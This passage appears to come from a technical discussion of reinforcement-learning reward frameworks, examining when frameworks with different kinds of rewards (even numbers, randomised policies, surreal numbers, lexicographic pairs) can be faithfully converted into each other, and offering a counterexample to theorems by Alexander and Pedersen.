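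The criterion is easy to meet if one framework allows all whole-number rewards and the other only even ones. To run an agent from the first framework in the second, we halve every reward before the agent receives it, so that a reward of 6 becomes 3. This halves all totals, so every comparison stays the same. To run an agent from the second framework in the first, we double every reward. But a framework whose only reward is 0 can't be equivalent to an ordinary one, because no agent in it ever does better than another.

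Alexander and Pedersen's theorems cover frameworks with whole-number rewards where agents, environments or both may act at random. A random agent can mix two policies in any proportion. If one policy earns 0 and the other earns 1, mixtures can earn 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, on average, in a rising sequence that stays below 1/2, while another mixture earns 3/4. Without randomness, all totals are whole numbers, and an endless rising sequence of whole numbers can't stay below another whole number. This is the generalised Archimedean property again, with steps of at least 1. An agent that can act at random therefore can't be faithfully converted to a framework without randomness. The proof doesn't work for fractions, and Alexander and Pedersen don't know whether their theorems hold when rewards can be any rational number. They leave infinite rewards for later work.

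As it stands, the criterion is too weak to show whether infinite rewards matter. Given two agents, a and b, that can run in environments with surreal rewards, we can convert every real-reward agent into b if its first action is to go left, and into a otherwise. We can then convert each surreal environment into one that pays 1 for going left if b does better than a in the surreal environment, 1 for any other first action if a does better, and nothing if they tie. If the real-reward agents don't act at random, this conversion preserves every comparison the criterion covers, even though it ignores everything about each agent except its first action.

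The same trick is a counterexample to Alexander and Pedersen's theorem that there is no faithful conversion from a framework without randomness to one where both agents and environments can be random. Their proof compares one agent's totals in two environments, but a faithful conversion only has to preserve comparisons between two agents in the same environment. The proof works if conversions must also preserve comparisons between environments.

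By this stronger criterion, lexicographically ordered pairs of real numbers are strictly richer rewards than real numbers. Suppose a framework allows every such pair as a reward and, for each pair, has an environment that gives that pair as a reward once, whatever the agent does. Converting all these environments into ones with real-valued rewards would assign each pair a real number while preserving the order of the pairs, which is impossible. Conversion in the opposite direction is possible, because an agent built for pairs can run in a real-valued environment if it receives each reward r as (0, r). But the proof uses only environments in which every agent gets the same reward, so it doesn't show that agents built for pairs are more intelligent.
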